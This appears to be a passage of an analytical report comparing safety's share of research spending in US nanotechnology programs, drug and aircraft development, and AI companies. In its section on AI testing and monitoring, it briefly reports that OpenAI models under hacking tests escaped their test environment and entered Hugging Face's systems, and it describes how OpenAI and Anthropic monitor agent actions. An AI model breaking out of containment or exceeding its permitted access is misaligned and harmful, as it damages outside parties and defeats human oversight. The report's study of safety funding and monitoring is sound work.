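A share also doesn't show whether researchers are studying the right questions. Of the 97 projects that the auditors accepted, 43 concerned human health and 25 concerned the environment, but only five were mainly about assessing exposure. Nineteen of the health projects addressed the same question, how nanomaterials interact with the body's cells and molecules. Among the environmental projects, three addressed the need that the government had ranked first and 11 addressed the one it had ranked fourth.

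### The audit of 2010 spending

In its first audit, GAO recommended clearer instructions on what to report as EHS research. The White House science office generally agreed with the findings. In a later audit, GAO found that the office had issued no new guidance as of February 2012.

In a later review, the auditors examined seven agencies that together supplied 93 percent of environmental, health and safety (EHS) money in 2010. They again read descriptions of every reported project and consulted officials. They could not establish that 43 of the 236 projects (18 percent) were mainly about risk. Those 43 projects accounted for $15.5 million of the $91.4 million the agencies reported to the auditors.

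Nearly half of the unclear projects came from the National Science Foundation, whose officials said they had included research with "some relevance" to EHS. Other cases were hard to classify under any rule. Studies of drugs that contain nanomaterials may test both safety and effectiveness, as clinical trials do, and better instruments for measuring particles are useful to toxicologists and manufacturers.

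The seven agencies' remaining $76 million was about 4 percent of all federal nanotechnology research funding in 2010. The corrected share had therefore risen from about 2.3 percent in four years, and the corrected funding had grown by a factor of about two and a half. Mislabeling inflated the reported figures in both years, but it does not explain this growth. The comparison is slightly rough because the auditors used a less strict test the second time. In 2008 they rejected projects that were not mainly about risk, while in 2012 they set aside projects whose purpose was unclear, some of which may have belonged in the category.

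Part of the growth in reported EHS spending since 2006 came from counting more agencies. The published figures left out the FDA and the Consumer Product Safety Commission until 2009, although the FDA had been studying nanomaterials for years. The two agencies spent $7.8 million on nanotechnology in 2010, which accounts for up to 15 percent of the growth.

GAO found several other inconsistencies between agencies:

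- **Mixed projects.** The National Science Foundation could split a project's cost between categories, while NIH had to put the whole cost of a single project into one.
- **Agency missions.** NIOSH and the FDA reported all of their nanotechnology research as EHS research because they considered it part of their mission. For NIOSH this included using nanotechnology to solve unrelated safety problems at work.
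- **Keyword searches.** NIH used a computer to find relevant projects, and it missed one because the description lacked the right words.
- **Types of budget figure.** The FDA reported the money it had committed in 2009 but the money it was authorized to commit in 2010.

None of these differences is large enough to turn 4 percent into 1 percent or 10 percent, but they mean that a change of half a percentage point from one year to the next may reflect bookkeeping. AI companies that published a safety share would face the same choices about how to count mixed projects.

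### The campaign for a 10 percent minimum

Some advocates wanted to reserve at least 10 percent of federal nanotechnology research money for environmental, health, and safety (EHS) research. In 2006 that would have been $135 million, more than four times the EHS spending left after the audit's corrections. In 2010 it would still have been about two and a half times the corrected amount.

Support for more research on risk was broad, though many supporters did not name a percentage. According to the Congressional Research Service, environmental and other groups thought the government was promoting nanotechnology without adequately studying its dangers, and at least one wanted a moratorium. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reviewed the 2008 federal environmental, health, and safety (EHS) strategy. It concluded that the government was spending far less on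 these risks than the strategy suggested, and that the amount might be inadequate. In 2012, the president's science advisers also asked for more EHS research.

One practical objection to a minimum was that the nanotechnology initiative had no central budget and no power over its member agencies, whereas Congress could apply the 2 percent rule for crop research to a single department. In 2006 the Environmental Protection Agency spent 82 percent of its nanotechnology money on environmental, health and safety (EHS) research, while the National Institute of Standards and Technology spent 3 percent. A law could have required 10 percent from every agency, including those with little expertise in toxicology, or 10 percent overall, in which case somebody would have needed the authority to make particular agencies pay. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) made a related point about proposals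 for more central direction, saying they did not fit the way the government usually funds research and might be hard to carry out.

Officials also objected in principle to fixed percentages. When the science advisers proposed reserving 0.3 percent of the initiative's money for its coordination office, the committee in charge replied that the office's budget should depend on the work it needed to do. The same argument applies to EHS research, which had no minimum share, and it is a good one if someone has adequately estimated what the necessary research would cost. But the National Research Council found no such estimate in the 2008 strategy, and GAO found that the 2011 strategy documents either omitted the costs or did not describe them sufficiently.

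The audits also suggest that agencies could have met a 10 percent target partly by relabeling projects. They had already counted work on water filters and gas sensors as EHS research when no law rewarded them for it. By 2015 the White House could report an EHS share above 10 percent in the coming year's request by using a broader count. A useful set-aside would have needed a strict definition of EHS research and regular audits of individual projects.

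Congress never enacted a minimum share for risk research. The 2003 law that gave the initiative a legal basis only required reports on spending in each category. In 2008 the House passed a bill to amend the law by 407 votes to 6, but the Senate did not act on it. The House passed a similar bill in 2009, and again the Senate did not act. In 2010 a House committee put the amendments into a larger science bill, but legislators removed them before it became law. Attempts in 2014 and 2015 had not gone beyond committees by the end of 2015. The initiative continued because Congress still funded the agencies each year.

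### What the research changed

EHS research has produced more knowledge about particular materials than about nanotechnology in general. In 2010 the projects most often studied carbon nanotubes, silver nanoparticles and titanium dioxide nanoparticles. Nanomaterials vary too much for a finding about one to apply to all, and size alone does not determine whether a particle is harmful. For carbon nanotubes, length and purity may also matter. Regulators can still assess a specific use of a specific material if the research exists.

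This research has its clearest practical use in workplaces, where people may inhale particles during manufacturing. NIOSH studies these exposures and recommends ways to prevent injury and illness. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which sets and enforces workplace standards, relies on other agencies for such research. By 2015 NIOSH was planning more guidance on titanium dioxide and carbon nanotubes, along with equipment and procedures to keep particles away from workers. It was also helping to add a public guide to workplace exposures and toxic effects to a larger research website.

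It is much harder to say how far this work has reduced exposure. In 2012 there was little information on how many workers were in contact with nanomaterials, so researchers lacked a baseline for measuring a decline. The government's EHS strategy also had no performance measures, targets or deadlines. Most of the people outside the federal government who answered GAO's survey thought the 2011 strategy was somewhat or very effective at addressing research needs. But the sample was not random, and a favorable view of a research plan is weak evidence that people are safer.

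Safety research had a limited effect on regulation in 2012, partly for legal reasons that research could not change. The Consumer Product Safety Commission had no authority to require approval of products before sale. The EPA required companies to report chemicals they made in large quantities, but a company could produce a nanomaterial in amounts too small to trigger the rule. Companies could add some nanomaterials to food without the FDA's knowledge, under an exemption for ingredients that experts generally recognize as safe. The FDA issued draft guidance in April 2012 on how food companies should assess changes in manufacturing, including the use of nanotechnology.

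A larger EHS budget would have given these agencies better evidence but not the power to demand information from companies. The federal share also covers only a small part of the world's nanotechnology research. The consulting firm Lux Research estimated global public and private funding at $18.5 billion in 2012, about ten times the US federal program.

### The decline after 2014

Between 2014 and 2024, the money that agencies reported for risk research and then for responsible development fell by almost half, while total nanotechnology spending rose by 43 percent. The fall was very uneven:

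| Agency | EHS research, 2014 | Responsible development, 2024 | Responsible development, 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health | $22.0 million | $19.1 million | $8.2 million |
| National Science Foundation | $21.5 million | $13.5 million | $3.2 million |
| Environmental Protection Agency | $15.5 million | $4.3 million | $2.8 million |
| Defense Department | $15.1 million | $1.1 million | $0 |
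| NIOSH | $11.0 million | $10.5 million | $0 |
| Food and Drug Administration | $9.3 million | $1.7 million | $1.3 million |
| Total, including other agencies | $102.1 million | $53.9 million | $15.5 million |

The FDA's reported decline in safety spending is misleading. Its total nanotechnology budget grew from $9.3 million to $12.4 million over the decade, but the agency used to report all of it under the safety category and now reports most of it under basic research and applications. Counting all of the FDA's spending as safety research, as before, would raise the 2024 share from 2.4 to 2.9 percent. The EPA's decline is more likely to be real, because the agency reported all of its nanotechnology research under the safety category in both years.

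Growth in other spending also lowered the safety share. NIH nearly doubled its nanotechnology spending, mainly on medical applications, while its safety spending fell slightly. If total spending had stayed at its 2014 level, the 2024 share would have been 3.4 percent.

As with nuclear power, a lower share could be reasonable for a maturing technology. But the National Science and Technology Council reports that applications are taking a growing part of the initiative's money and that companies are submitting more medical products containing nanomaterials to the FDA for review. More products could mean more exposure, and new materials raise safety questions of their own. Companies' own tests may answer some of these questions, but the federal figures don't include those tests.

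The 2026 request would cut funding for responsible development by 68 percent from the 2025 estimate and funding for the whole initiative by 32 percent. It includes no nanotechnology money for NIOSH, the agency that studies workers' exposure to nanomaterials.

The 1.1 percent in the request may not match what agencies spend. The National Science and Technology Council warned in 2015 that spending often exceeds requests, because some agencies identify nanotechnology projects only after funding them. Congress also gave NIH far more for 2026 than the president had requested, so the agency's safety research may be cut less than planned.

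Still, the request shows that a share is vulnerable to cuts when no law protects it. If a set-aside like the genome institute's had kept nanotechnology's safety share at its 2025 level, the 2026 request would have included about $33.5 million for responsible development, more than twice what the president proposed.

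## Drugs and aircraft: safety as a share of company development costs

*Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, by the physician Maximilian Schons, estimates that 50 to 90 percent of drug development costs go to safety and quality. That is far above the share in any government program except perhaps nuclear research. The spending also differs in kind, because drug companies mostly pay to test their own products.

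Cost studies support the claim that testing is the largest expense in drug development, but not that all of it is safety work. Safety work alone makes up roughly 10 to 50 percent of development costs, depending mainly on how much of the cost of clinical trials one includes.

### How the estimate adds up

Schons breaks down the cost of a drug that takes $1 billion to bring to approval:

| Item | Cost |
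|---|---|
| Failed candidates | $330 million |
| Process development and manufacturing | $100 million |
| Preclinical development, including animal experiments | $225 million |
| Clinical trials | $335 million |

The items add up to $990 million. About two thirds of the manufacturing money, or $66 million, pays for meeting strict quality and testing standards. Schons adds this to the cost of trials, animal studies and failed candidates, and concludes that companies spend between one and ten dollars on safety and quality for every dollar of other development, which gives the 50 to 90 percent share.

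Clinical trials, failed candidates and production quality come to $731 million, or 74 percent of the total. To reach 90 percent, another $160 million would have to count as safety work. That would include most of preclinical development, which also covers repeated laboratory work to improve the drug. Without the failed candidates, the safety total falls to $401 million, or 41 percent, before adding the cost of animal studies.

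The $335 million for clinical trials is also hard to reproduce. Schons's average costs and numbers of trials give about $155 million. He adds that the cost of tying up money for years makes up 25 to 50 percent of each category, but even at 50 percent the total would be only $310 million.

### What the cost studies measured

Sertkaya and Berger (2024), in *Drug Development*, a report for the US health department, describe what companies test at each stage. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimate what each stage costs for one approved drug:

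| Stage | What the company does | Cash cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nonclinical | Finds a compound and tests it in cells and animals | $11.8 million |
| Phase 1 | Tests safety and dose in 20 to 100 people | $7.1 million |
| Phase 2 | Tests safety, dose and early signs of benefit in several hundred patients | $21.0 million |
| Phase 3 | Tests safety and benefit in 300 to 3,000 patients or more | $89.3 million |
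| Review | Applies to the FDA for approval | $2.6 million |
| Phase 4 | Studies rare side effects and other questions after approval | $40.9 million |

The trial cost estimates come from thousands of contracts that drug companies negotiated with the people who run the trials. A phase 3 trial costs about $53,000 per patient and enrolls 630 patients on average, for a total of roughly $33.5 million. A new drug typically needs about three phase 3 trials.

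The stages add up to $172.7 million, far below the sums that drug companies usually quote, partly because this total covers only a drug that succeeds. To include the failures, the researchers divide the cost of each stage by the chance that a drug entering it will reach the market, which proportionally raises the cost of early stages the most. Only about one in eight drugs that enter phase 1 reaches the market, so $7.1 million of phase 1 trials becomes about $57 million per approved drug. For phase 3 the chance is 58 percent, so $89.3 million becomes about $154 million.

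The other addition is the cost of capital, the return that investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited for the drug to go on sale. Sertkaya and colleagues set it at 11 percent a year after inflation. With both additions the total is $879.3 million:

| Component | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cash spent on the approved drug | $172.7 million | 20% |
| Cash spent on failed candidates | $343.1 million | 39% |
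| Cost of capital | $363.5 million | 41% |

*Cost of Developing a New Drug* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2014) gives a much larger total, $2,558 million, based on a survey of ten companies about 106 drugs. The cost of capital made up 45 percent of that total. The companies reported their own costs, and outside researchers cannot see the data.

The two studies' estimates differ much less for the share that goes to clinical trials. With failures included, this share is 69 percent of cash costs in the survey and 61 percent in the study based on contracts. Adding the cost of capital lowers these shares to 57 and 53 percent. A literature review by Simoens and Huys (2021), *R&D Costs of New Medicines*, found a range of 50 to 58 percent. The agreement between the two studies is weaker evidence than it looks, because Sertkaya and colleagues had no direct data on nonclinical costs and used DiMasi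 and colleagues' ratio of nonclinical to clinical spending.

Company budgets provide a separate check. PhRMA (2022), the trade association of large drug companies in the United States, reports that its members spent $102.3 billion on research and development in 2021, with 49 percent going to the three phases of trials before approval and 15 percent to preclinical work. The trials' true share was probably somewhat higher, because companies left 18 percent of the money unclassified. *The Pharmaceutical Industry in Figures* (2026), from the industry's European federation, EFPIA, gives the trials' share as 45 percent in 2024.

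The PhRMA survey also misses most of the industry. *Comprehensive measurement of biopharmaceutical R&D investment* (Chandra, Drum and colleagues, 2024) puts worldwide R&D spending at $276 billion in 2021. Smaller companies, many of which have no drug in late trials, may well spend a larger share of their money on early research.

### Separating safety from efficacy

A comparison with AI should leave out the cost of capital, because AI companies' research budgets do not include it. Clinical testing and review add to this cost because they take about eight years and tie up a company's money until it can sell its drug. That part could arguably be kept, but it is a cost of delay rather than money spent on tests.

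Spending on failed drug candidates should not automatically count as safety spending either. It paid for the same kinds of chemistry, animal studies and trials as spending on successful drugs, so counting all of it would include even the cost of inventing the abandoned drugs.

The harder problem is dividing the cost of trials between safety and efficacy, meaning whether the drug works. None of these studies does so, and any division is an assumption. Let *s* be the fraction of phase 2 and phase 3 costs that counts as safety work. Phase 1 can count in full because it mainly tests safety and dose. Half of the nonclinical stage is a rough allowance for toxicity tests in animals. Phase 4 is left out because it follows approval. For one approved drug, in millions of dollars, the safety share is then

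(5.9 + 7.1 + 110.3 × *s*) ÷ 131.8.

| Fraction of phase 2 and 3 that counts as safety | Safety share |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| A quarter | 31% |
| Half | 52% |
| All | 94% |

The 10 percent figure assumes that companies would run identical trials just to prove that their drugs work. This is too low, because recording and investigating side effects takes extra work. Allowing half for safety is fairly generous, since statisticians usually choose the size of a phase 3 trial so that it can detect a benefit. A reasonable range is therefore about 10 to 52 percent. Counting all or none of the nonclinical stage, instead of the guessed share, changes the result by less than five percentage points.

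Schons's upper figure of 90 percent is close to the figure in the last row. It is a fair estimate of the share of a successful drug's development cost that goes to all testing, but it is far too high for safety testing alone.

The same method works on the PhRMA budgets, which include failed candidates at every stage. Excluding phase 4 and unclassified spending, the safety share is 24 percent if none of the phase 2 and 3 spending counts as safety, and 53 percent if half of it does. The low end is higher here because many drugs go through phase 1 but never reach the expensive later trials.

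These shares would be smaller if they were measured against sales instead of research and development spending. PhRMA's members had sales of $483 billion in 2021, and the same safety work was about 3.5 to 8 percent of that. Neither calculation includes the cost of checking drugs as they leave the factory, because PhRMA's definition of research excludes routine quality control.

### Why companies pay for so much testing

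Drug companies can't sell a new drug until they have produced certain evidence required by law, but no law sets a percentage they must spend on safety. As Sertkaya and Berger describe it, a company must first submit animal data and a trial plan to the FDA, which has 30 days to raise problems before the company may test the drug on people. After the trials, the company must show that the drug is safe and effective and that its factory can make it properly. The FDA then approves the drug only for particular uses.

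This means companies can't earn revenue from a product until they have tested it. Suppose a drug has passed phase 2 and would earn $1 billion after production costs if the FDA approved it. At the average success rate of 58 percent, the chance to sell it is worth about $580 million, while the phase 3 trials cost about $89 million. An executive who cares only about profit would pay for the trials.

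Drug law sets what a company must show, and the company spends whatever that requires. Safety's share of development costs therefore depends on the standard of evidence, the price of running trials and the cost of everything else in development. For the genome project's set-aside, by contrast, Congress fixed the amount of money and let scholars decide what to study.

A fall in the share can therefore be an improvement. Sertkaya and Berger estimated that more efficient FDA review could save 27.1 percent of development costs, trial designs that researchers can adjust partway through could save 22.8 percent, and simpler trial plans could save 22.2 percent. If these reforms produced equally good evidence, patients would be just as safe with less spending on tests. An agency with a set-aside, however, must spend the required percentage even if it finds a cheaper way to answer the same questions.

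Under an approval rule, a company has little commercial reason to investigate a hazard that the regulator does not ask about, especially if the results could delay its product. Scholars funded by a set-aside can choose to study such hazards when their funder allows it.

The rule does not explain all of the testing. Doctors and insurers would probably want evidence that an expensive drug works even if the FDA did not require it. The Congressional Budget Office's *Research and Development in the Pharmaceutical Industry* also notes that company research spending includes trials done for marketing. But much of the drug industry's safety share comes from a legal requirement to test drugs before selling them, and a company without such a requirement would have to spend the money voluntarily.

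### Aircraft

Aircraft makers also need a regulator's approval before airlines can carry passengers in a new model. Schons puts the cost of developing a passenger airplane at $10 billion or more, including hundreds of millions for testing and certification. Testing and certification would then account for between 2 and 9 percent of a $10 billion program. He also suggests manufacturers spend about as much on testing and quality assurance as on manufacturing, or half of the two combined. He calls his investigation brief and says the ratio needs more study, so neither figure is a firm benchmark.

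The gap between them exists because most aircraft safety work is built-in. When engineers calculate how strong a wing must be, they are also deciding the plane's weight and fuel use. One test flight can measure both handling near a stall and fuel consumption. As with pipes in a nuclear plant, only the formal tests have a separate cost.

### Product tests and research on unknown hazards

One objection to using the drug share as a benchmark for AI is that testing a product differs from studying unknown hazards. A trial tests one drug, and the company has to start again with the next. Research into why a whole class of drugs damages the heart could help every company avoid the problem, but no company needs it to get its own product approved. An industry can therefore spend most of its development money on tests and very little on such research.

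Much of AI safety work is also product testing. Schons matches the steps of drug development with those of building an AI model. He pairs toxicology with tests for dangerous abilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself without permission or deceive people. He pairs tests of a drug's stability at different temperatures with tests of whether a model stays accurate and resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its restrictions). He finds no AI equivalent of clinical trials, in which researchers test a product under controlled conditions in the real world before its release. The safety share of drug development costs is therefore a reasonable comparison for spending on model evaluations, but not for research on controlling future models.

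The objection also draws too sharp a distinction. Doctors in a trial record every harmful event, whether or not they think the drug caused it, so a trial can reveal a danger that nobody had predicted. Larger trials can reveal rarer dangers. If a side effect affects each patient with probability *p*, the chance that none of *n* patients has it is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 5 percent when *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 patients with no case, researchers can be 95 percent confident that the side effect affects fewer than one patient in 1,000. Three average phase 3 trials have 1,890 patients in total, enough to rule out side effects more common than about one in 630 if every patient took the drug. Companies and doctors may discover rarer ones only after the drug is on sale.

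AI evaluators must also account for people who deliberately use the product to cause harm, which drug trials are not designed to do. Schons applies the rule of three to this problem. To show that fewer than one in 1,000 well-funded groups could get dangerous help from a model, a company would need about 3,000 attempts by separate teams, all unsuccessful. At $1 million per attempt, the study would cost $3 billion, compared with about $30 million for a phase 3 drug trial.

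For a model that cost $100 million to train, that study would account for 97 percent of the combined cost of training and testing. The same study with amateurs who have $1,000 each would cost $3 million, or about 3 percent of the combined cost. The minimum Schons recommends, $10 million for such a model, would pay for either the amateur study or ten attempts by well-funded teams. If all ten teams failed, the company could rule out only success rates above about one in four.

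## AI's own share, measured on matching terms

In one week of July 2026, safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that the AI company Anthropic used for research and development. In March, around 3.4 percent of the staff at four leading AI companies worked full-time on safety. Neither figure is directly comparable with the benchmarks, which are all shares of money.

### Computing at Anthropic

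The estimate that safety work used 6 percent of AI research compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which proposes ways for the public to follow what AI companies are doing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* says the estimate covers July 13 to 20. AI-driven research used about 12 percent of the same compute.

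One of Anthropic's reasons for tracking computing is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process" (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). A company can log how many hours each chip spent on each job, but not easily how much of an engineer's attention went to safety.

Of the benchmarks, the drug companies' shares are most like Anthropic's figure, because both denominators include the cost of developing products but not the cost of supplying them to customers.

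Safety's share of computing in a single week can be misleading, though. Suppose a company uses 6 units of computing a week for safety and 94 for everything else while it is training a large model. When the training ends, the other work drops to 54 units. Safety's share rises from 6 to 10 percent, although the safety researchers are doing the same work as before.

Anthropic also warns that safety research usually needs much less computing than training a leading model, so the share doesn't directly show the company's total effort, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. A rough correction is possible. Suppose a safety researcher uses half as much computing as other researchers do, and let *s* be the fraction of research staff who work on safety. Then

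0.5*s* ÷ (0.5*s* + 1 − *s*) = 0.06,

which gives *s* ≈ 11 percent. If computing makes up 80 percent of research costs and equal salaries make up the rest, safety's share of spending is

0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 11% ≈ 7 percent.

If computing is only half of research costs, safety's share is about 9 percent. The correction is small because computing is so expensive. With computing at 80 percent of costs, the share would reach 13 percent only if safety researchers each used a tenth as much computing as their colleagues and made up 39 percent of the research staff, which seems too high.

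The estimate of 7 to 9 percent for Anthropic is just below the 10 to 52 percent range for drugs. The 10 percent figure assumes that none of the cost of the larger clinical trials counts as safety work. Under any more generous assumption, drug companies spend a far larger share on safety than Anthropic does. But most of drug companies' safety spending pays for tests that the law requires for each product, while Anthropic chose how much computing to give to safety.

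### Staff at four companies

The 3.4 percent figure comes from Olson, who calls it "a rough estimate". She counted 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mentat notes that the companies differ enormously. OpenAI has roughly 200 safety staff, and xAI reportedly has two or three. That leaves about 170 for Google DeepMind and Anthropic together, so the average doesn't describe any of the four companies very well.

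The staff figure may be consistent with the estimate that 11 percent of Anthropic's researchers work on safety, because the two have different denominators. Olson's total covers all employees, including people in sales, law and recruitment. If a third of the 11,000 did research, her 373 would be about 10 percent of the research staff. Research staff is also the better denominator for comparison with the genome institute, whose 5 percent is a share of its budget for outside research, which excludes its own administrators.

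A count of full-time safety staff leaves out engineers who sometimes work on safety. If 1,000 of the other employees spent a tenth of their time on safety, they would add the equivalent of 100 full-time people and raise the share from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. The share would reach 5 percent of all staff only if Olson had missed about 177 people, nearly half as many as she found.

The share may also have changed since March. Mentat notes that news reports three days after Olson's column said OpenAI planned to nearly double its headcount in 2026. The share will fall unless the number of safety staff grows as quickly.

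None of the benchmark shares is based on staff counts. Safety researchers usually need less computing than their colleagues, so safety's share of a company's staff will tend to be higher than its share of spending. The staff share was probably also higher than the spending share in the genome project.

### Papers and blog posts

Publications are easy to count because anyone can download the titles. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, up to 2025. In its fitted trends, safety's share of publications rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic.

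Readers of the analysis pointed out problems that could produce these trends even if the research had not changed. Anthropic publishes many of its safety articles on a separate website, which the analysis did not cover. Google DeepMind publishes a lot of work in the natural sciences, which adds to its total but has little to do with its chatbots.

The more basic problem is that AI companies rarely publish research that would help a competitor build a better model. They share safety research more freely because doing so often helps their reputation and does them little harm. Suppose a company has 10 safety researchers and 90 others, and each finishes one study a year. It publishes 8 of the 10 safety studies but only 12 of the other 90. Safety then makes up 40 percent of its publications but 10 percent of its research. If the company published less of its other research, safety's share of its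 publications would rise further.

Counts that cover the whole field have a different weakness. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024) describes one such count, in which Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2 percent of AI research concerned safety. The share was 5 percent among papers by American authors from 2017 to 2021, or roughly 8,600 of 172,621, and 1 percent for China.

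Georgetown's broad definition of safety included problems such as bias, so the 2 percent covers research on both social effects and technical failures. The papers mostly predate ChatGPT, and OpenAI was not a major contributor, so the share describes academic AI research several years ago much better than it describes the companies that now build the leading models. Publishing a paper costs about the same whether the study used one chip or thousands, so neither count can be converted into a share of money.

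### Data centers in the denominator

Much of an AI company's computing serves customers instead of research. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a company might divide its computing. The numbers are illustrative, not any company's data:

| Use | Share of all computing |
|---|---|
| Research to make models more capable | 64% |
| Safety research and other research with little effect on capabilities | 4% |
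| Programs that check customers' requests for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Idle | 7% |

Safety takes 4 percent of the company's computing and research of both kinds takes 68 percent, so safety's share of research is 4 ÷ 68 ≈ 6 percent, about the same as Anthropic's. The gap between safety's share of research and its share of all computing would be wider at a company with more customers. If serving customers took half of all computing and research took a third, the same 6 percent of research would be 2 percent of the total.

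Adding the cost of building data centers changes the result much more. Suppose a company spends $10 billion a year on research, including $600 million on safety, and pays $50 billion for new data centers in the same year. Safety falls from 6 percent of the research budget to 1 percent of the combined spending. The 1 percent figure counts the full cost of the data centers in one year, although they will last for several. Spreading the $50 billion over five years raises safety's share to 3 percent.

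Even 3 percent may be too low, because the research budget already includes some of the cost of data centers. When a company rents computing power, the rent pays for the owner's buildings and chips. Adding the construction cost to the rent would count the same machines twice.

Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the company's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. Five percent of that, following the genome institute's rule, would be $40 billion, nearly a third of the $131 billion he says the company has on hand. But the commitments include computing for customers, so they depend more on how many people Anthropic expects to use its products than on how much research would make those products safe.

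A critic could go further and measure safety research against the whole industry's computing. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. If each of them gave 4 percent of its computing to safety research and nobody else gave any, safety would get less than 2 percent of the world total.

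The cost of data centers belongs in the denominator only when the benchmark includes the cost of equivalent buildings, and most benchmarks do not. The 37 percent figure for nuclear research in 1986 leaves out the cost of building power plants, and the drug shares leave out routine production. The right denominator for comparison with either is the cost of AI research, including the computing that researchers use.

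### Testing, monitoring and training in the numerator

The numerator for AI can grow as much as the denominator, depending on which activities count as safety work. Besides doing safety research, AI companies test their models for dangerous abilities, monitor them in use, protect them from theft and train them to follow instructions. Drug companies' safety shares include the equivalent of testing for dangerous abilities, but the genome and nanotechnology shares include none of these activities.

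In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking skills escaped their closed test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. In August, OpenAI began running a new monitoring system for its riskiest work. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the system adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Monitoring is therefore 20 ÷ 120, or about 17 percent, of the total computing cost of that work.

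Its share of all the company's computing depends on how much work the system covers. If it covers a fraction *c* of the original computing, monitoring takes up

0.2*c* ÷ (1 + 0.2*c*)

of the new total. That is about 2 percent if the system covers a tenth of the computing and 9 percent if it covers half.

Monitoring AI agents is AI's equivalent of the sealed rooms in a biology laboratory, and it hardly appears in a count of staff. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's systems check its AI agents' actions before they take effect, and blocked about 0.002 percent of more than a billion decisions in August. A separate system flags about 100,000 records of completed work each week, and people review only the 50 or so most serious. Nearly all the cost of this monitoring is computing.

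OpenAI also stopped one type of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened and tested its research systems, and it paused its largest planned training run. A delay like this can be among the most costly things a company does for safety, but its effect on the safety share of computing is misleading. If total computing falls by a fifth during a pause, a safety program that used 6 percent of the old total uses 7.5 percent of the new one without having grown.

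Security is harder to classify. Securing a model's files protects against both misuse by criminals and copying by competitors, so a company would pay for much of that protection even if its models were harmless. Evaluations, like clinical trials, serve both safety and commercial purposes. For example, testing whether a model can find flaws in software measures a capability that could be dangerous and that customers may want.

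Counting instruction training as safety work can change the share most, because training models to follow instructions may use a lot of computing. In Larsen and Dean's example, safety's share of all computing grows quickly as the definition of safety work widens. The last two rows of the table below assume that testing and instruction training together take either a tenth or a quarter of the computing used for capabilities research.

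| Work in the numerator | Share of all computing |
|---|---|
| Safety research | 4% |
| Safety research and checks for misuse | 8% |
| Both, plus a tenth of capabilities research | 14% |
| Both, plus a quarter of capabilities research | 24% |

A company could report a share six times as large under the widest definition as under the narrowest, and the larger share would be well within the range for drugs.

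The researchers who have tried to write a rule for such cases count doubtful work as capabilities research. Larsen and Dean include any computing that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, argue that it is better to label some harmless work as capabilities research than to let real capabilities research pass as something else. They want to slow AI development by limiting the computing used for capabilities, and a company under such a limit would have a strong incentive to relabel its projects.

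Larsen and Dean's rule makes sense for that purpose but gives a low safety share. The auditors of the nanotechnology program counted a project if its main purpose was to study risks, even if it had other benefits. A method for finding faults in a model would pass the auditors' test, but it would fail Larsen and Dean's if engineers could also use it to build a more capable model. A share calculated by Larsen and Dean's rule is therefore a minimum when compared with the audited nanotechnology figures.

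Westover and Sheffield also treat work that uses little computing as negligible. This is reasonable if the aim is to limit the growth of capabilities, but it would be a serious omission in a comparison with the genome project. A legal scholar who studies how employers use AI may need no special chips, so a company could hire a hundred such scholars without changing the share of its computing that goes to safety.

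### How outsiders could check a company's share

Nobody outside Anthropic has audited its 6 percent figure the way government auditors examined nanotechnology projects. The company plans to let evaluators from several outside organizations work inside it, with access to its data, and monitor figures like this one.

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that all leading developers regularly report how they use their computing and that independent auditors check the reports. Larsen and Dean describe how a company would produce one:

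1. It logs every job on its chips, with the user, the type of chip and the number of hours.
2. It converts the hours into a common unit, since an hour on a new chip does more work than an hour on an old one.
3. AI systems and people sort the jobs by purpose.
4. It estimates how much computing stood idle and publishes the totals.

An auditor would then have to confirm that the logged jobs match the report and that the company left no computing out. The nanotechnology auditors faced similar disputes about what projects were for, but they did not have to search for undisclosed laboratories.

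### AI and the benchmark programs side by side

The genome program's figure should be compared with the share of a government's AI research budget that goes to ethics, and the nanotechnology program's with the share that goes to safety. Suppose a government spends $1 billion on AI research, including $30 million on social effects and $20 million on keeping AI systems under control. The ethics share is 3 percent and the safety share is 2 percent. If the government also buys a $500 million supercomputer for university researchers and counts it as AI research, the shares fall to 2 and 1.3 percent.

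Company figures can't substitute for a government's share, so the table below has dashes for public AI research, meaning the figures are missing, not zero.

Of the AI figures, only Anthropic's share of research computing has a reasonably close benchmark. Its similarity in size to the genome institute's 5 percent is a coincidence, because Anthropic's share covers chips running safety experiments and the institute's pays scholars to study social effects. The gap between Anthropic and the nuclear sponsors would remain after most corrections to either figure. However, the nuclear share includes a government regulator's research budget, so an equivalent AI figure would have to combine public and private research.

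| Program | Safety share | Numerator | Denominator | Year | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI: Anthropic | About 6% | Safety work | Computing for research and development | July 2026 | Fair: the company's own estimate for one week |
| AI: four companies | About 3.4% | Full-time safety staff | All employees | March 2026 | Low: a columnist's rough count, with no definition of safety staff |
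| AI: OpenAI | About 17% | Monitoring | Computing cost of the monitored work | August 2026 | Fair: the company's own estimate, for part of its work |
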